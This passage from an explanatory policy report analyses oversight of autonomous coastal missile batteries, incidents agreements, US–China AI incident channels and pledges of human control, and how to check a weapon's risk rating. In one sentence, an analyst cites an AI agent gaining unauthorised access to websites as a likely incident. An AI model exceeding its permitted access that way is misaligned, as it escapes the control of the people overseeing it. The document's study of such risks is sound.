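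The commander can also limit launches. If headquarters had to approve every launch, and approved only 20 against a newly labelled convoy until someone confirmed the label, the batteries would fire 20 missiles at a false track instead of 640. In a real invasion, the same limit would hold back 40 batteries that could otherwise fire 480 missiles in the first minute. Somebody must therefore be able to lift it quickly, and the risk file should name that person.

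A commander can change the orders for an operation but not the navy's software contract. The defence ministry can require the navy to report changes to its track labels and can pay for independent cameras, but it is too far from the operation to catch a false track in time. The commander and the ministry therefore both need to attend to a network rating, with one of them named as its owner.

The batteries also need a rule for what to do when they lose contact with headquarters. If they stop firing, an enemy can disable them by jamming the link, but if they keep attacking everything labelled hostile, nobody can correct their mistakes. Scharre suggests that unmanned vehicles in this position might be allowed to use limited, proportional force to defend themselves. For the coastal batteries, that could mean firing only at a ship that has already fired on them.

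### Rules for encounters between adversaries

Governments cannot inspect each other's software, but they can watch what a ship or drone does. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz build on this in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They outline an "international autonomous incidents agreement" with rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet, especially at sea and in the air. It could also provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultation between the two militaries, and a hotline. They offer it as a preliminary idea for discussion and do not specifically advocate it.

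Their main model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by their ships and arranged regular consultations. An older model is prize law, which from the 12th century developed rules about which ships a captain could attack and how to treat their crews. Captains at sea were out of contact with their governments, as an autonomous vessel may be.

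One possible rule is a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous systems fire only if fired upon. A country could announce this by itself and hope that others follow. In the strait, the rule would end the exchange at the lock-on, because the battery would not fire first. It would help less if a false track had already caused a launch, since the other side could then fire back without breaking the rule. If both sides answered missile for missile, the loop gain would be exactly 1 and, on average, the exchange would continue at the same size until one side ran out of missiles. If each side instead fired one missile for every two it received, the gain would be 0.25, and four mistaken launches would grow to a total of only about eight across both sides. An agreement should therefore limit the size of a reply as well as forbid the first shot.

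Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that countries hurt themselves by breaking. An army that refuses to accept surrender, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. Prize law in the First World War was different, because a submarine that surfaced to obey it risked attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Countries would have a similar incentive to break a shoot-second rule wherever the first shot is likely to win, such as when two swarms meet at close range.

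Countries could also mark autonomous systems with lights or radio signals, and keep them out of certain areas. A marking helps only if the other side believes and understands it, and a battery that can change mode at the press of a button would be hard to mark reliably. Exclusion areas are hardest to agree on where both countries claim the same waters, which is where they would be most useful. An agreement could require weapons that are out of contact when a ceasefire begins, like the robot submarine in Leys's scenario, to stop attacking after a fixed time without orders.

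Similar agreements have had mixed results. The United States and China signed maritime safety agreements in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters continued. India and China fought in 2020 despite their border agreements, but both generally avoided using firearms, which Horowitz and Scharre think probably reduced deaths. Rules may therefore limit the damage from an incident even when they fail to prevent it. The UN expert group's new mandate concerns the weapons themselves, so rules for encounters would probably need separate talks. Some talks of this kind already take place. The US and Chinese militaries reviewed their rules for air and sea encounters in Shanghai in November 2026, according to the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

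### Pausing under fire

A market halt applies to every firm on the exchange, but a military force can pause only its own weapons. Its opponent may keep firing and may destroy the paused weapons.

How much the battery loses by pausing depends partly on its distance from the frigate. Suppose the frigate fires first from 30 kilometres away and the battery waits 60 seconds before firing back. Missiles flying at 300 metres a second take 100 seconds to arrive, so the battery has 40 seconds left, enough to launch 8 of its own. From 10 kilometres, the frigate's missiles would arrive after 33 seconds, while the battery was still waiting, and it might never fire.

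Reserves are another reason the decision to pause should be made at network level or above. If an enemy close to the coast fires one missile every 5 seconds during a 60-second pause, and each destroys a battery, a commander with 40 batteries loses 12 and still has 28 with 448 missiles. The crew of one battery could lose everything in the same minute, so they would have good reason to resist a pause that their commander could accept.

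A pause gives people time to intervene. In the earlier exchange with a gain of 1.2, A's missiles would last 28.5 minutes instead of 9.5 if A waited an extra 60 seconds before each reply, and 47.5 minutes if B also waited.

An enemy who knows about the pause can exploit it, perhaps by firing a cheap drone to trigger it and then attacking before it ends. Keeping the pause secret reduces that danger, but the enemy may then interpret the silence as preparation for a larger attack. A government could reasonably announce that it will pause before retaliating without saying for how long.

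### Hotlines and the US–China channel

During a pause, leaders need a way to reach each other. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Whether a hotline is fast enough depends on how long the exchange lasts. A hotline that takes five minutes to produce a ceasefire would be useless in the strait, where the shooting would probably end within two. In the 9.5-minute exchange, A would have launched about 129 missiles after five minutes, so a ceasefire would prevent the launch of the other 511.

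A warning must also reach the people watching the sensors. In 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket that looked like an American submarine-launched missile on Russian radar. Scharre recounts that aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch before the military identified the rocket as harmless. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the Russian radar crews.

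The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel for AI for several years. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

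On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. China confirmed it the next day in almost the same words, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. A military working group on that subject met in early November.

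Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the United States and China were establishing an AI channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, as reported in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The details were still unsettled when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The two presidents were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

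Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident, who would staff each end of a channel for reporting one, and how one government could assure the other that an attack was not deliberate. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites. He expected the channel to need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. These staff might be the right people to explain a hacking incident, but they could not order 40 batteries to stop firing, so a channel for autonomous weapons needs an officer at each end who can reach the joint commander.

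After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's published account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as saying that AI should remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

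*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published on the Czech site Centrum.cz, asks whether a human would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. If a commander's single order to defend the strait is enough, the coastal network could launch all 640 missiles automatically. Four launches at a frigate might not count as a major operation.

### Errors in a finished rating

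Someone who receives a rating can check the file for five common errors, even without technical knowledge of the weapon.

| Error | How it shows | Coastal example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the part one owns | Everything left out belongs to another organisation | The army excludes the navy's radar, although the battery acts on its data within 2 seconds |
| Widening until nobody can act | The file names no owner, or only "the international community" | A file on regional tension never mentions the rule that fires on a lock-on |
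| Comparing ratings made at different levels | One list contains ratings with different boundaries, or with none stated | The battery, rated alone, looks safer than a rival weapon rated inside the network |
| Moving the boundary after an accident | The accident report and the earlier file list different parts, with no dated revision | After a ferry sinks, headquarters software disappears from "the system" |
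| Counting the same safeguard twice | One person, switch or database appears on several lines | The operator appears as a check on the battery, the track and the decision to retaliate |

The first two errors are opposites, so correcting one can easily cause the other. The assessor can avoid both by allowing an exclusion only if the file includes either the reason the item is harmless or the names of the entry and the person that cover it.

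Comparisons across levels can mislead in either direction. With the error rates assumed earlier, the network seems ten times better than one battery. But a ship must pass all 40 separate batteries, and the network is about 400 times better than the 40 combined. However, each mistake by the network can use 640 missiles, compared with 4 for a mistake by a single battery.

An assessor who learns something from an accident should change the boundary openly, keeping the old version in the file with a note of what it missed. Readers can then judge how reliable the assessor's other exclusions are.

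Double counting can make a weapon look far safer than it is. Suppose the operator misses 1 in 10 wrong tracks. If a file lists the operator as three independent checks, the calculated chance of a mistake getting through is 1 in 1,000. But if all three checks are the same person looking at the same screen, the actual chance is still 1 in 10.

The US C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, comes closer to having two separate safeguards. According to Scharre, its software blocks fire around friendly aircraft, and a person verifies each target before the system fires. The safeguards are still not fully separate if the person relies on the same radar picture as the software.

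### A model entry for the risk file

This invented entry is for a joint commander who must decide whether the 40 coastal batteries may use automatic mode with shared tracks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1, dated before the first use of automatic mode |
| Loss | A missile hits a friendly or civilian ship |
| Boundary | 40 batteries with their operators and service crews; the radars, satellites and drones that supply tracks; headquarters software and staff; the ship register; the data links |
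| Rating | Well into the complex half and near the top for coupling, assuming wartime conditions and operators who see only the shared track |
| Damage potential | 32 missiles for one false track if the limit of two batteries per track works; 640 if it fails |
| Safeguards, each counted once | The two-battery limit; headquarters' order to stop, which takes 90 seconds |
| Exclusions | Fuel contractor: a gauge gives 6 hours' warning. Enemy reactions: covered in the defence ministry's entry on both sides' forces; this entry assumes that a hostile radar may lock on at any time |
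| Owner | Joint commander for coastal defence |
| New rating required after | Any change to track labels, shared software, the ship register or crew numbers; any false "hostile" label, even if no battery fires |
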